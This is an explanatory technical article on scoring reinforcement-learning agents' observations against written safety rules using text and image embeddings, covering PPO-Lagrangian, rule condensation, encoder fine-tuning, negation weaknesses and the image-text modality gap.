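# Scoring an Agent's Observations Against Written Safety Rules with Embeddings

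## How a written safety rule becomes a risk score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent gets an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action, and a number called the reward measures how well the task is going. Over many episodes, or complete runs of the task, training adjusts the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, for behaviour that people want to rule out, such as a robot knocking over a vase or a car touching a barrier.

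A programmer usually supplies that cost by writing a function for each rule. An alternative is to start from the rule text, which is the safety constraint written in ordinary language, such as "stay away from the lava". A neural network turns the rule text and each observation into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists gives a risk score for that observation. Training then uses a predicted cost, derived from the risk score, in place of the hand-written one.

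### Why cost functions are hard to write

A cost function takes the state of the world and the agent's action and returns a number, usually 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The true cost is the number that the simulator or a human-written function assigns when the agent actually breaks the rule. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so the true cost is easy to compute once someone has written the function.

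Writing it down takes training. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, gave the example "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". Its formal version is

Σₜ 1[the state at step t is lava] × 1[no earlier state was water] = 0

where each 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Plenty of people who might own a household robot could produce the sentence, and few of them the sum. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, point to a different difficulty, which is completeness. A cost function for "do not go near anything that could damage you" needs a list of every harmful object in the environment, and the agent can run into whatever the programmer left off the list at no cost.

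Tetteh and Fleming (2026) note in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* that the cost in common driving benchmarks stays at zero until a collision. A car heading for a barrier therefore gets no direct indication of the danger. A score computed from each camera image might rise earlier, but this has to be tested experimentally.

A mistaken cost function can produce an unsafe agent even if the training algorithm works perfectly. One objection to constraints is therefore that they only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) respond in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that cost functions, like reward functions, can come from human data. They conjecture that such cost functions would transfer well between tasks. For example, a cost for hitting a human is relevant whatever the agent is building.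 Deriving a cost function from a written rule is one attempt to get this kind of reusable function.

### Constrained decision processes and PPO-Lagrangian

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function and a cost function. Most versions add a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards and costs count for less. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect in an episode, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The task is to

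maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget, the amount of expected cost per episode that the designer allows. Tetteh and Fleming, for instance, set d to 25 in a racing task where each episode lasts 1,000 steps and contact with a barrier costs 1.

One could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out in advance which penalty will give the level of safety they want. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Yang and colleagues mention agents that do not move.

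PPO-Lagrangian lets the size of the penalty adjust itself during training. Its base is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that collects a batch of experience and estimates for each action an advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than they usually do from that state. PPO then makes the actions with a positive advantage more probable, while a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability too far in one update. PPO-Lagrangian makes a second set of estimates for cost. It multiplies the cost part by a weight λ, the multiplier, and subtracts it from the reward part. In formal terms the algorithm looks for

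max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

This is equivalent to the constrained problem. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and a growing λ can push the whole expression down without limit, so no such policy can be the maximum. If the policy stays within the budget, the lowest value comes from setting λ × (C(π) − d) to zero, and only the reward remains. In training, the multiplier moves a little after each batch:

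λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

with η a small step size. Cost above the budget raises the multiplier and cost below it lowers the multiplier.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent crosses a grid in which some tiles are lava. A shortcut over four lava tiles earns a return of 5, and a detour around them earns 4. Each lava tile adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 1. When the multiplier λ is 0, the agent takes the shortcut. The shortcut's cost is 3 over budget, so a step size of 0.1 raises λ to 0.3. The shortcut is now worth 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8, so the agent switches to the detour. The detour has a cost of 0, which is 1 under budget, so λ falls to 0.2, the shortcut is worth 4.2, and the agent goes back to the lava. Real policies shift more gradually, but this swinging also happens in practice. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel,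 2020) describes oscillation and overshoot in the multiplier as a cause of violations during training.

With the same numbers, the best policy within the budget takes the shortcut in one episode out of four, for an average cost of exactly 1 and an average return of 4.25. The budget limits only the average cost, so a single episode can go well over it. Someone who means "never" has to set the budget to zero, and the multiplier can then only rise or stay the same. The rule "stay away from the lava" doesn't specify a budget, and in Lou and colleagues' method the designer sets it separately.

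PPO-Lagrangian holds cost down but sacrifices much of the return. Ray and colleagues tested it with true costs on 18 robot tasks and compared it with plain PPO, which ignores cost. On average, PPO-Lagrangian's overshoot of the cost budget was 2.6% of plain PPO's, and its return was 24% of plain PPO's. Constrained Policy Optimization, a competing algorithm that calculates a new penalty at every update, had 78% of plain PPO's return but also 59% of its overshoot.

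### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text, an image or a trajectory (the record of what an agent did over many steps) into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. This vector is called the input's embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a single number seldom means anything alone. The vector's direction matters because inputs that the encoder treats as alike get vectors that point in similar directions. An encoder is "frozen" if nobody changes its weights to adapt it to the task.

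Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only direction counts.

Encoders commonly acquire this property through contrastive training, which uses pairs of inputs labelled by whether they belong together. Lou and colleagues use a simple version on pairs of rules. The label Y is 1 if both rules forbid the same thing and 0 if they do not, and training reduces the loss ½(Y − cos)², where cos is the cosine between the two embeddings. If "stay away from the lava" and "do not step on molten rock" start with a cosine of 0.5, the loss is 0.125, and training lowers it by turning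 the embeddings towards each other. A rule about lava and a rule about grass with the same starting cosine have the same loss, but because Y = 0, training turns their embeddings apart. Since this training only compares rules with other rules, how well a rule lines up with a description of an event still depends largely on what the encoder learned before, from general text.

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues published in 2021, extends the idea to images. Its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images, so that an image's embedding is similar to that of its own caption but not to those of other images' captions. This makes sentences and images directly comparable. ViT-B/32 is the smaller of the versions used in this line of research. Its image encoder scales a frame to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 49 square patches, which the network combines into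 a single embedding. Models that link images and text are called vision-language models.

### From the rule text to the agent

Lou and colleagues' method includes all the steps in their simplest form. The earlier grid now has tiles of lava, water and grass, and the agent must collect objects in it.

At the start of an episode, the training program picks a written rule, here "stay away from the lava". GPT-3.5, a language model that generates text, rewrites the rule to be shorter and less ambiguous. An encoder from the BERT family, a language model suited to representing text, then turns the shortened rule into an embedding. This happens once per episode because the rule does not change while the agent is moving. The program compares observations with the embedding, and the policy also takes the embedding as an input, so one agent can behave differently under different rules.

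At each step, a small program called a descriptor uses the agent's observation and action to fill in a template. The result is a text-based observation, such as "the agent is on lava". The encoder that embedded the rule also embeds this sentence, and the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is the risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold T, the predicted cost for that step is 1; otherwise it is 0. The vectors below are invented and have only three numbers each, so readers can check the arithmetic.

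| Text | Invented embedding | Cosine with the rule | Predicted cost at T = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: "stay away from the lava" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | – | – |
| "The agent is on lava" | (0.9, 0.4, 0.17) | 0.96 | 1 |
| "The agent is on grass" | (0.3, 0.2, 0.93) | 0.36 | 0 |

For the lava sentence, the products add up to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.17 = 0.96. Both vectors have a length of almost exactly 1, so dividing by their lengths barely changes the result. The grass sentence gives 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36. Lou and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 for their grid.

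PPO-Lagrangian then runs as before, but with predicted costs in place of the true costs, which the agent never receives during training. If the agent crosses lava on four steps and the score flags each of them, the episode has a predicted cost of 4, and the multiplier rises or falls accordingly.

The method's weak step is inferring a violation from similarity. Lou and colleagues reason that an observation close in meaning to the rule probably shows the agent in a situation that the rule forbids. But a prohibition and a report of its breach are different kinds of sentence, and presumably they get similar embeddings mainly because both are about lava. A sentence about standing beside the lava could therefore also score above 0.4, even though no rule was broken. Somebody also has to write the templates by hand, and a hazard with no template never reaches the encoder.

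CLIP doesn't need the descriptor, because its image encoder embeds the rendered frame directly. The program compares that embedding with the embeddings of a caption bank, a fixed set of sentences describing safe and dangerous scenes. Tetteh and Fleming use four safe captions and four dangerous ones, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and average the cosines within each group. They compute the caption embeddings once and store them, so a new frame takes about 7 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

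### Where researchers have tried it

Four simulated environments recur in the experiments. In Hazard-World-Grid, the setting of the lava example, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key for rewards of 1, 2 and 3 that shrink as time passes. Each episode's rule names lava, water or grass as the terrain to avoid. The environment derives from HazardWorld, for which Yang and colleagues gathered 984 rules for the grid from crowdworkers. In SafetyGoal, a robot drives across a plane to a goal that moves each time the robot reaches it. The plane contains 8, 16 or 24 objects of four hazard types, and the rule forbids one of the types. Lou and colleagues built SafetyGoal on a task from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of safe reinforcement learning environments that expands Safety Gym by Ray and colleagues.

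MetaDrive is a driving simulator that generates its own roads. Tetteh and Fleming use Easy, Medium and Hard settings, with larger maps and denser traffic at each step, and a collision does not end the episode. FormulaOne, also from Safety-Gymnasium, puts a race car on a walled track with seven goals to reach in order. Its two harder levels, L1 and L2, each have 200 road barriers, and L2 crowds them around the goals.

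The earliest work trained models specifically for this task. In 2020, Prakash and colleagues trained a checker to recognise violations of a written rule, using true costs as labels. Yang and colleagues, in a NeurIPS 2021 paper, trained an interpreter that marks the forbidden cells in the agent's view. Later work used the similarity between images and sentences as a reward. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on CLIP's similarity to a single sentence. In 2024, Huang and colleagues introduced VLM-RL, which rewards a driving agent for resembling a description of safe driving more than one of danger. Lou and colleagues used similarity between sentences in constrained training the same year. In June 2026, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported that CLIP's danger score rises several steps before a collision in FormulaOne. Their September paper found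 no such rise on that track's hardest level, and their October audit, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), found that the score mainly followed how closely a frame resembled the general scene in the captions.

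## Wording the rule and encoding it as a vector

The rule "stay away from the lava" names its hazard, but people often write rules less directly. They explain why something is dangerous, or they list what is safe and leave the reader to infer the rest. For example, "your boots protect you on lava and grass, but you cannot swim" means that the agent should avoid water, but the only terrains it mentions are the two safe ones. The rule's embedding will probably be more similar to "the agent is on lava" than to "the agent is in water", and the agent would then receive predicted costs on the wrong tiles.

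### Condensing the rule

Lou and colleagues gave each of their tasks 20 freely worded rules. GPT-3.5 should reduce each rule to the object or behaviour it forbids. For the rule about the boots, a good result would be "do not enter the water". The language model infers that someone who cannot swim should stay out of water, which cosine similarity cannot do.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, use the same step for teams of agents. In their example, "go to your target point without collision and avoid those circles" is condensed to "Avoid the collisions; Avoid the Blue Hazard Zone". The condensed version omits the target point because reaching it is the task, not a safety rule. It also replaces "those circles" with the name of a hazard, which the language model could hardly have guessed from the rule alone. The prompt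 helps by including templates that describe what the agents can observe. It also includes a few example rules with their condensed versions, and instructions to write one clear sentence with uniform vocabulary and no superfluous modifiers.

Lou and colleagues tested condensation with an ablation, removing it while keeping the rest of the method. They used "longpath", a grid layout in which lava covers everything except one winding path. The agent broke the rule an average of 3.2 times per episode with condensation and 6.8 times when the encoder received the original wording. The reward was about the same in both cases, but the predicted costs were much less accurate without condensation, so misread rules probably caused the extra violations.

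This result comes from only one layout and four training runs per method. Longpath also has no water or grass, so the only rules the agent can break there are about lava. If the encoder mistook the boots rule for a lava rule, the agent would be needlessly careful on this layout, but the number of violations would not rise. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about mistakes of that kind.

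Condensation can also change what a rule means. In "do not touch the lava while carrying the box", the last four words are a modifier, and a language model instructed to remove superfluous modifiers might drop them. The agent would then learn a stricter rule than the one the person wrote, and no later step would detect the change. Lou and colleagues' algorithm condenses the rule again at the start of every episode. With a fixed list of 20 rules, it would be safer to condense each rule once, store the result and have a person read it before training.

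### Fine-tuning the encoder on pairs of rules

The model all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a small member of the Sentence-BERT family, encodes the condensed rule as a vector. Sentence-BERT models produce one vector for a whole sentence, whereas plain BERT produces one for every word or part of a word. Training adjusts the sentence vectors so that the cosine between two of them reflects how similar the sentences are in meaning.

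Lou and colleagues then fine-tune this encoder, which means that they continue its training on data from the task. They use the contrastive loss from the previous section, averaged over a batch of n pairs of condensed rules:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ½ (Yᵢ − cos(aᵢ, bᵢ))²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the embeddings of the two rules in pair i, and Yᵢ is again 1 if they forbid the same thing and 0 otherwise.

The loss pulls the vectors for "keep out of the water" and "do not swim" towards the same direction, although the two rules share no important word. It pushes the vectors for a lava rule and a water rule apart only until they are at right angles, because the term for an unrelated pair is smallest at a cosine of 0. The slope of each term with respect to the cosine is cos − Y, so it is four times as steep for an unrelated pair with a cosine of 0.8 as for one with a cosine of 0.2.

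If the loss reached zero on the grid, the vectors for all 20 rules would lie along three directions, one each for lava, water and grass. The encoder would then capture only which terrain a rule is about. That is enough for this environment, where every rule is a ban and only the terrain varies.

The fine-tuning takes only ten rounds of 128 random pairs. Twenty rules form only 190 different pairs, so if the pairs came from the task's own rules, the encoder saw each one about seven times. Wang and colleagues instead fine-tune on a different set of rules from the one their agents train with, which makes it harder for the encoder to succeed by memorising. In their ablation on a task with two four-legged robots, leaving out the fine-tuning raised the cost from 5.8 to 10.5 and lowered the reward from 11.6 to 6.3.

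Lou and colleagues measured the effect on the predicted costs directly, using the "random" layout, where patches of lava, water and grass are scattered over the grid. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the score flags. The last two columns of the table convert the paper's percentages into counts for every 1,000 real violations.

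| Encoder | Precision | Recall | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With fine-tuning | 89.8% | 98.0% | 20 | 111 |
| Without fine-tuning | 87.4% | 86.6% | 134 | 125 |

Most of the gain is in missed violations, which fall by 85%, while false alarms fall by only about a tenth. Choosing a different threshold for the original encoder might achieve some of this gain without fine-tuning.

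### What an untrained encoder can and cannot do

Another ablation replaces the sentence encoder with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Lou and colleagues trained the LSTM from random weights for ten rounds with the same contrastive loss. Its cost predictions were very poor, and the agent that learned from them failed. Another agent, which still took the LSTM's rule embeddings as an input to its policy but trained on true costs, performed very well.

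The two results are consistent because the rule embedding has two uses, each with different requirements for the encoder. For the policy, the embedding only has to work as a label, so any encoder that gives different rules distinct vectors is enough. If the lava rule always produces one vector and the water rule another, an agent trained with true costs is penalized for touching lava whenever the first vector is present, and it gradually learns what that vector means.

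Cost prediction has no such feedback, so the link between a rule and a report like "the agent is on lava" has to come from pre-training on general text. The LSTM was trained on only 1,280 pairs of short rules.

The experiment changes both the type of network and the pre-training, so it cannot separate their effects. It does show that an agent's good behaviour under true costs is no evidence that its encoder can predict costs. An agent may follow 20 written rules well even if its encoder has learned almost nothing about lava.

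### Why the method needs "not" to count for little

The method works only if "do not touch lava" and "the agent touches lava" have a cosine similarity above the threshold, even though the first sentence forbids what the second reports. It therefore relies on "not" having little effect on the embedding. If the encoder placed a statement and its denial far apart, the score would miss violations.

Sentence encoders do tend to behave this way. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used a public collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program added a negation to the first sentence of each pair, or removed one, and Cao compared the result with the original. Cao tested eight recent encoders and two older ones. Lou and colleagues' encoder was not tested, but one of the older models, all-mpnet-base-v2, comes from the same public library.

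With each of the recent encoders, the cosine between a sentence and its negation was between 0.6 and 1. Lou and colleagues set thresholds of 0.4 and 0.55 in their two environments, so adding "not" to a sentence would not by itself bring the cosine below either threshold. However, a rule and an observation differ in more than one word, and their cosine will usually be lower than that of a sentence and its negation.

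Cao also compared the negations with paraphrases. Among pairs that people had rated as almost identical in meaning, the original sentence was closer to its partner than to its negation in only 77% of cases. Among pairs rated as roughly similar, the negation was closer in slightly more than half of cases. For example, the encoder bge-base-en-v1.5 gives the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine of 0.88 with a close paraphrase and 0.96 with its negation. The negation scored higher with eight of the nine encoders Cao tried on this headline, and the ninth produced a tie. Cao concludes that similarity scores from these encoders depend more on topic and sentence structure than on negation.

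CLIP has the same weakness. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested whether it could choose the correct caption for a photograph from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption stated what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

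A score so far below chance points to a systematic error. The models often chose a caption that said a visible object was absent, such as "this image does not include a dog" for a photograph of a dog. The word "dog" raises the caption's similarity to the photograph, and "not" hardly lowers it. Larger versions of CLIP, with up to seven times as many parameters, did no better. In a caption bank, a safe caption such as "there is no barrier ahead" would probably match frames that show a barrier.

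The word does leave a trace in the embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models of the CLIP type by subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many different concepts. The difference was 31% as long as an embedding, and it pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. For two vectors of length 1, a difference of length 0.31 corresponds to a cosine of

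1 − 0.31²/2 ≈ 0.95

which is in the range that Cao found for sentence encoders. "Not" thus shifts the embedding in a consistent way, but only slightly. Images barely register the shift. Their average value along the "not" direction was −0.017 when they contained the concept and +0.008 when they did not. The signs are correct, and the values are too small to affect most comparisons.

### Rules that prescribe and rules with exceptions

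Ignoring "not" causes no problems if every rule is a ban, but other kinds of rule fail because of how the method works. The similarities in this table are expectations based on shared topic, not measurements.

| Rule | Observation | Is the rule broken? | Likely similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not touch lava | The agent touches lava | Yes | High | Correct |
| Stay on the grass | The agent is on grass | No | High | False alarm |
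| Stay on the grass | The agent is on lava | Yes | Lower | Missed violation |
| Avoid water unless carrying the key | The agent is in water without the key | Yes | High | Correct |
| Avoid water unless carrying the key | The agent is in water with the key | No | High | False alarm |

The rule "Stay on the grass" produces the worst outcome because the agent receives a predicted cost on each step where it obeys and none when it leaves the grass. Once the total cost exceeds the budget, training drives the agent off the grass. A random score would be less harmful because it would not consistently reward disobedience. The published results for the grid do not show this problem because all of the grid's rules name a terrain to avoid.

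Condensing the rule could turn it into a ban, such as "do not step on lava or water". The language model would then need a complete list of terrains other than grass. Hand-written cost functions have the same problem.

The exception fails for a different reason. "Avoid water unless carrying the key" becomes a single vector that reflects both water and the key. "Unless" makes the prohibition depend on the key, but cosine similarity can't apply that condition. An observation that mentions both the water and the key shares more words with the rule than one that mentions only the water, so the permitted case could get the higher risk score. Condensing the rule to "avoid water" removes this problem but also loses the exception.

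### Repairs for negation

Researchers have proposed several ways to make encoders more sensitive to negation. Cao's leaves the encoder as it is and changes how the comparison weighs its output. Given a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, Cao calculates how much more each position k in the vectors adds to the cosine with the paraphrase than to the cosine with the negation. The average of this difference over many examples, v̄ₖ, then determines the weight of the position:

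wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a v̄ⱼ)

Positions that help distinguish paraphrases from negations get more weight. The constant a sets how much more, and at a = 0 all positions are weighted equally. Cao reports significant improvements on both simple and complex negation tasks, and the original embedding can still be used for other purposes.

Fine-tuning is the more common approach. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains the encoder MPNet on sets of three contrasting sentences written by a language model, and finds that the variety of examples matters more than their number. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negations, and its recall in image searches with negated queries rose by 10%. They report a 28% gain in multiple-choice accuracy in their abstract but a 40% gain in their introduction.

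An encoder that better separates a sentence from its negation could make a similarity-based cost worse. "Do not touch lava" would move away from "the agent touches lava", so the score would miss violations that it now catches. "Stay on the grass" would remain close to "the agent is on grass" because the two agree, so the false alarm would persist. Treating low similarity as danger does not help either, because a low score could mean that the observation contradicts the rule or that it is unrelated to it.

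Judging separately whether the rule is broken avoids this difficulty. Wang and colleagues have a small language model read the rule and the observation and answer yes or no, and they use similarity only to measure relevance. Lou and colleagues tried language models without any similarity score, again on longpath. GPT-4 recognised far more of the violations than GPT-3.5, but the agent still learned a worse policy with GPT-4 than with the similarity score. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

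Such a judge would need its own test on negated rules, particularly if it works from images. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on questions containing negations and found significant weaknesses. As model size increased, performance first fell and then recovered, so a somewhat larger model is not always a safer choice.

### How to word a rule

The simplest way around negation is to describe the violation instead of the ban. If the rule text is "the agent touches the lava", the rule and the observation both describe what happens, and the encoder's treatment of "not" no longer matters. Tetteh and Fleming's danger captions already have this form. The change should not hurt the policy, since the LSTM experiment suggests that the policy can use any embedding that tells the rules apart. This recommendation is inferred from the studies of negation, so both wordings are worth testing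 on a few observations with known answers before training.

The sentence should use the same word for the hazard as the text-based observations do, and it should not mention anything safe. Violations on longpath more than doubled when the encoder received the original wording. Alhamoud and colleagues' results are another reason to avoid phrases like "grass is not a problem", at least with CLIP, because mentioning an object raises the similarity even when the sentence denies it.

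Each sentence should cover one hazard, as in Wang and colleagues' condensed example, which separates collisions from the hazard zone. The contrastive loss has only two labels, and neither fits a pair in which one rule forbids lava and the other forbids lava and water. The program could embed each sentence separately and use the highest score.

Fine-tuning requires several wordings of the rule for each hazard, because the loss works by pulling together the vectors of rules that mean the same thing. Fine-tuning raised recall from 86.6% to 98.0%, which justifies writing the extra wordings. Holding some of them out of fine-tuning allows a test of whether the gain extends to sentences the encoder has not seen.

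Prescriptions and exceptions need rewriting by hand. "Stay on the grass" has to become one sentence for each terrain it rules out. For "avoid water unless carrying the key", the program can check for the key and apply "the agent is in water" only when the agent lacks it. This check reintroduces a small part of the hand-written cost function, but it is needed because a cosine cannot evaluate the condition.

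## Choosing what the score sees of the world

To compare an observation with the rule's vector, the program must turn the observation into a vector too. The agent's own observation is rarely in a suitable form. In MetaDrive, for example, the policy acts on a list of 259 numbers, which neither a sentence encoder nor CLIP can take as input.

A descriptor can turn the simulator's state into a sentence, a captioning model can write a sentence about the rendered frame, or an image encoder can embed the frame directly. These options lose different information and rely on different people or models to locate the hazard.

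| Method | Who locates the hazard | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The programmer, using the simulator's state | Anything without a template |
| Captioning model | The model, from its training captions | Anything the caption leaves out |
| Image encoder | The encoder, from its training on captioned images | Small details, much of the spatial arrangement, anything off camera |

### Templates filled in from the simulator

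The descriptor that Lou and colleagues use reads the simulator's data, so it doesn't mistake water for grass.

A grid needs very few sentences. If the descriptor has one each for lava, water, grass and bare floor, 20 rules give only 80 pairs of rule and sentence. The cost function is then a table with 80 entries, and someone could compute and check every cosine before training. Any mistake in the table is systematic. If the cosine between one rule and "the agent is on lava" falls below the threshold, the agent can cross lava at no cost in every episode with that rule.

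The main objection to templates is that they leave the embedding with little to do. To write "the agent stepped on lava", the descriptor has to check which tile the agent is on, which is the same check a hand-written cost function for lava makes. The embedding then only has to match "lava" in that sentence with "lava" in the rule. The method never uses the true cost, but the descriptor reads the same simulator state that determines it. Lou and colleagues criticise Yang and colleagues' interpreter for having to model every entity in the environment. Their own descriptor also has to identify the entities, but it avoids the extra learning because the simulator supplies them.

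An advantage of this method is that a programmer can write the descriptor without knowing the rule. The same few templates work for "keep off the lava", for the rule about the boots, and for rules written later, whereas a hand-written cost function needs a programmer each time. A descriptor also helps with incomplete hazard lists, because a programmer can include "the agent touches a cactus" without considering whether cacti are dangerous. It is uncertain whether that sentence would have a high cosine similarity with "do not go near anything that could damage you". Lou and colleagues' experiments don't settle this, because each of their rules forbids one of three terrains or one of four hazard types.

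This defence is convincing when users keep adding rules in their own words, but weak for a fixed list. In a few minutes, a person could write down which terrain each of 20 rules forbids. GPT-3.5 already rewrites every rule, so it could also choose the forbidden terrain from a list of three, and the program could then compare two labels without a cosine or threshold. The published experiments are small enough for this simpler method, so they don't show that the embedding is necessary.

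### Sentences written by a captioning model

Lou and colleagues mention captioning models as an alternative to templates but do not test one. A captioning model works from images, so it could describe what a real robot's camera sees, where no simulator state exists. But it has to recognise hazards from what it learned in training. A model trained on photographs may describe an orange tile in a grid as an orange tile, which would poorly match a rule about lava.

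The model's description can also omit what matters to the rule, because the rule is normally not part of the model's input. The description might be "a robot in a room with coloured shapes" while the robot is touching a hazard. The wording can vary between similar frames, which changes the cosine even when the danger is the same. Asking a fixed question, such as "What is the robot touching?", would reduce both problems, but somebody would have to write one for each kind of event, as with templates.

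*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asks a vision-language model to list the objects in a camera image from a car and then rate the scene from 0 (critical) to 1 (ideal). In one failure shown in the paper, the model mentions a large curved wall on the right but still rates the scene 0.8. A similarity score might have flagged the scene because of the word "wall", but it would also flag walls that the car passes safely. The description therefore has to state how the car is moving relative to the objects, as well as identify them correctly.

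### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP can embed a frame without a sentence describing it, but its image and text embeddings are less directly comparable than you would expect from its training objective. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that they occupy completely separate regions of the embedding space. The same separation occurs in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

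The paper traces the gap to the start of training. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce two different cones. Contrastive training then preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) disputes this explanation. It simulates ideal conditions that eliminate the proposed causes and still finds a gap at the end of training, so it attributes the gap to contrastive training. For a risk score, the cause matters less than the fact that ordinary fine-tuning does not remove the gap.

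A common measure is the difference between the two averages, which *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) writes as

Δ = μᵥ − μₜ

where μᵥ is the average image embedding and μₜ the average text embedding, after scaling every embedding to length 1. The length of Δ indicates the size of the gap.

FormulaOne shows what this means for a threshold. In the October audit by Tetteh and Fleming, safe and dangerous captions have an average cosine of 0.88 with each other. In their September paper, Tetteh and Fleming report a rescaled danger score that averages 0.624 on the hardest level, which corresponds to a cosine of

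2 × 0.624 − 1 ≈ 0.25

between a frame and the danger captions. Two captions with opposite meanings are thus far more similar to each other than a frame is to either group. The threshold of 0.4 that Lou and colleagues use for sentences would probably flag no frame at all. The similarities also vary so little that 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds more coarsely than 32-bit, leaves only about 17 distinct values.

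Comparing two captions on the same frame removes part of the problem. Let v be the image embedding, and write the caption embeddings as the average text embedding plus a remainder, t₁ = μₜ + d₁ and t₂ = μₜ + d₂. With all embeddings at length 1, the difference between the two cosines is

v · t₁ − v · t₂ = v · d₁ − v · d₂

The average text embedding μₜ cancels in the difference, so its distance from the images has no effect. This is a good reason to use a caption bank with both safe and dangerous captions instead of a single danger sentence, where μₜ would not cancel.

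One could instead try to close the gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference in averages explains most, but not all, of the gap. It notes that earlier attempts to close the gap by shifting the averages or removing a few directions nearly always made the embeddings worse at matching images with text. Methods that change the training have done better. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes added loss terms that improved retrieval or image classification, but they require retraining the encoder rather than keeping it frozen.

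Switching to another version of CLIP is unlikely to help. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) finds the gap in OpenAI's CLIP, the LAION version and FLAVA, another image-text model. The angles between images and texts stay largely consistent across CLIP versions, so much of what one version gets right or wrong should carry over to another.

### Small hazards and spatial relations

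The image encoder has to find the hazard in FormulaOne's frames after CLIP shrinks them from 256 by 256 pixels to 224 by 224. ViT-B/32 then divides each frame into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while the larger ViT-L/14 divides it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

Suppose a distant barrier covers 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the image. Its area is a quarter of a ViT-B/32 patch and more than a ViT-L/14 patch. In both models the final embedding summarises the entire frame, which is mostly track and sky. CLIP also learned from captions, which usually describe the main subject of a picture, so its training did little to make it preserve small objects in the background. Smaller patches might help, but Tetteh and Fleming didn't test this. Their two encoders differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of patch size.

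Flat hazards are harder still. In PointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task, the hazards are discs 2 centimetres high on the floor. They are obvious from above but nearly invisible from the robot's own camera. If that camera had a 60-degree vertical field of view and were level with a disc 2 metres away, the disc's edge would be about 2 pixels high in CLIP's input.

Tetteh and Fleming increased the height of the discs to 60 centimetres while keeping the robot's movements identical. Their confidence value, a number from 0 to 1 computed from the caption similarities, changed by an average of 0.14, so the encoder responded to the taller discs. But the change did not make the robot's camera detectably more informative than the overhead camera about when the robot would enter a hazard. A visible hazard therefore does not guarantee a useful score. In their wider comparison of four cameras, no view worked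 best everywhere.

Hazards can also be missing from the image that CLIP encodes. Frames from Bullet Safety-Gym, a simulator in which a car avoids puddles and a moving box, are 480 by 360 pixels. CLIP's preprocessing crops each frame to a central square, which removes a quarter of the width and can cut out a puddle near the left or right edge. A single frame also doesn't show speed, because it looks the same at 5 and at 50 kilometres per hour.

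The score can miss even a large, visible hazard if the rule depends on where things are. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found in 2023 that CLIP-type encoders behave much like bags of words, so their embeddings reflect which things are present more than how they are arranged. Tong and colleagues reported in 2024 that visually distinct images can get nearly identical embeddings. Tetteh and Fleming cite both results as reasons to doubt that CLIP detects hazards.

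This weakness particularly affects safety rules because most of them concern relations, such as being on the lava, near a person or about to hit a barrier. A scene with a car driving alongside a barrier contains almost the same objects as one with a car heading straight into it. A template avoids this problem because the simulator provides exact positions and directions.

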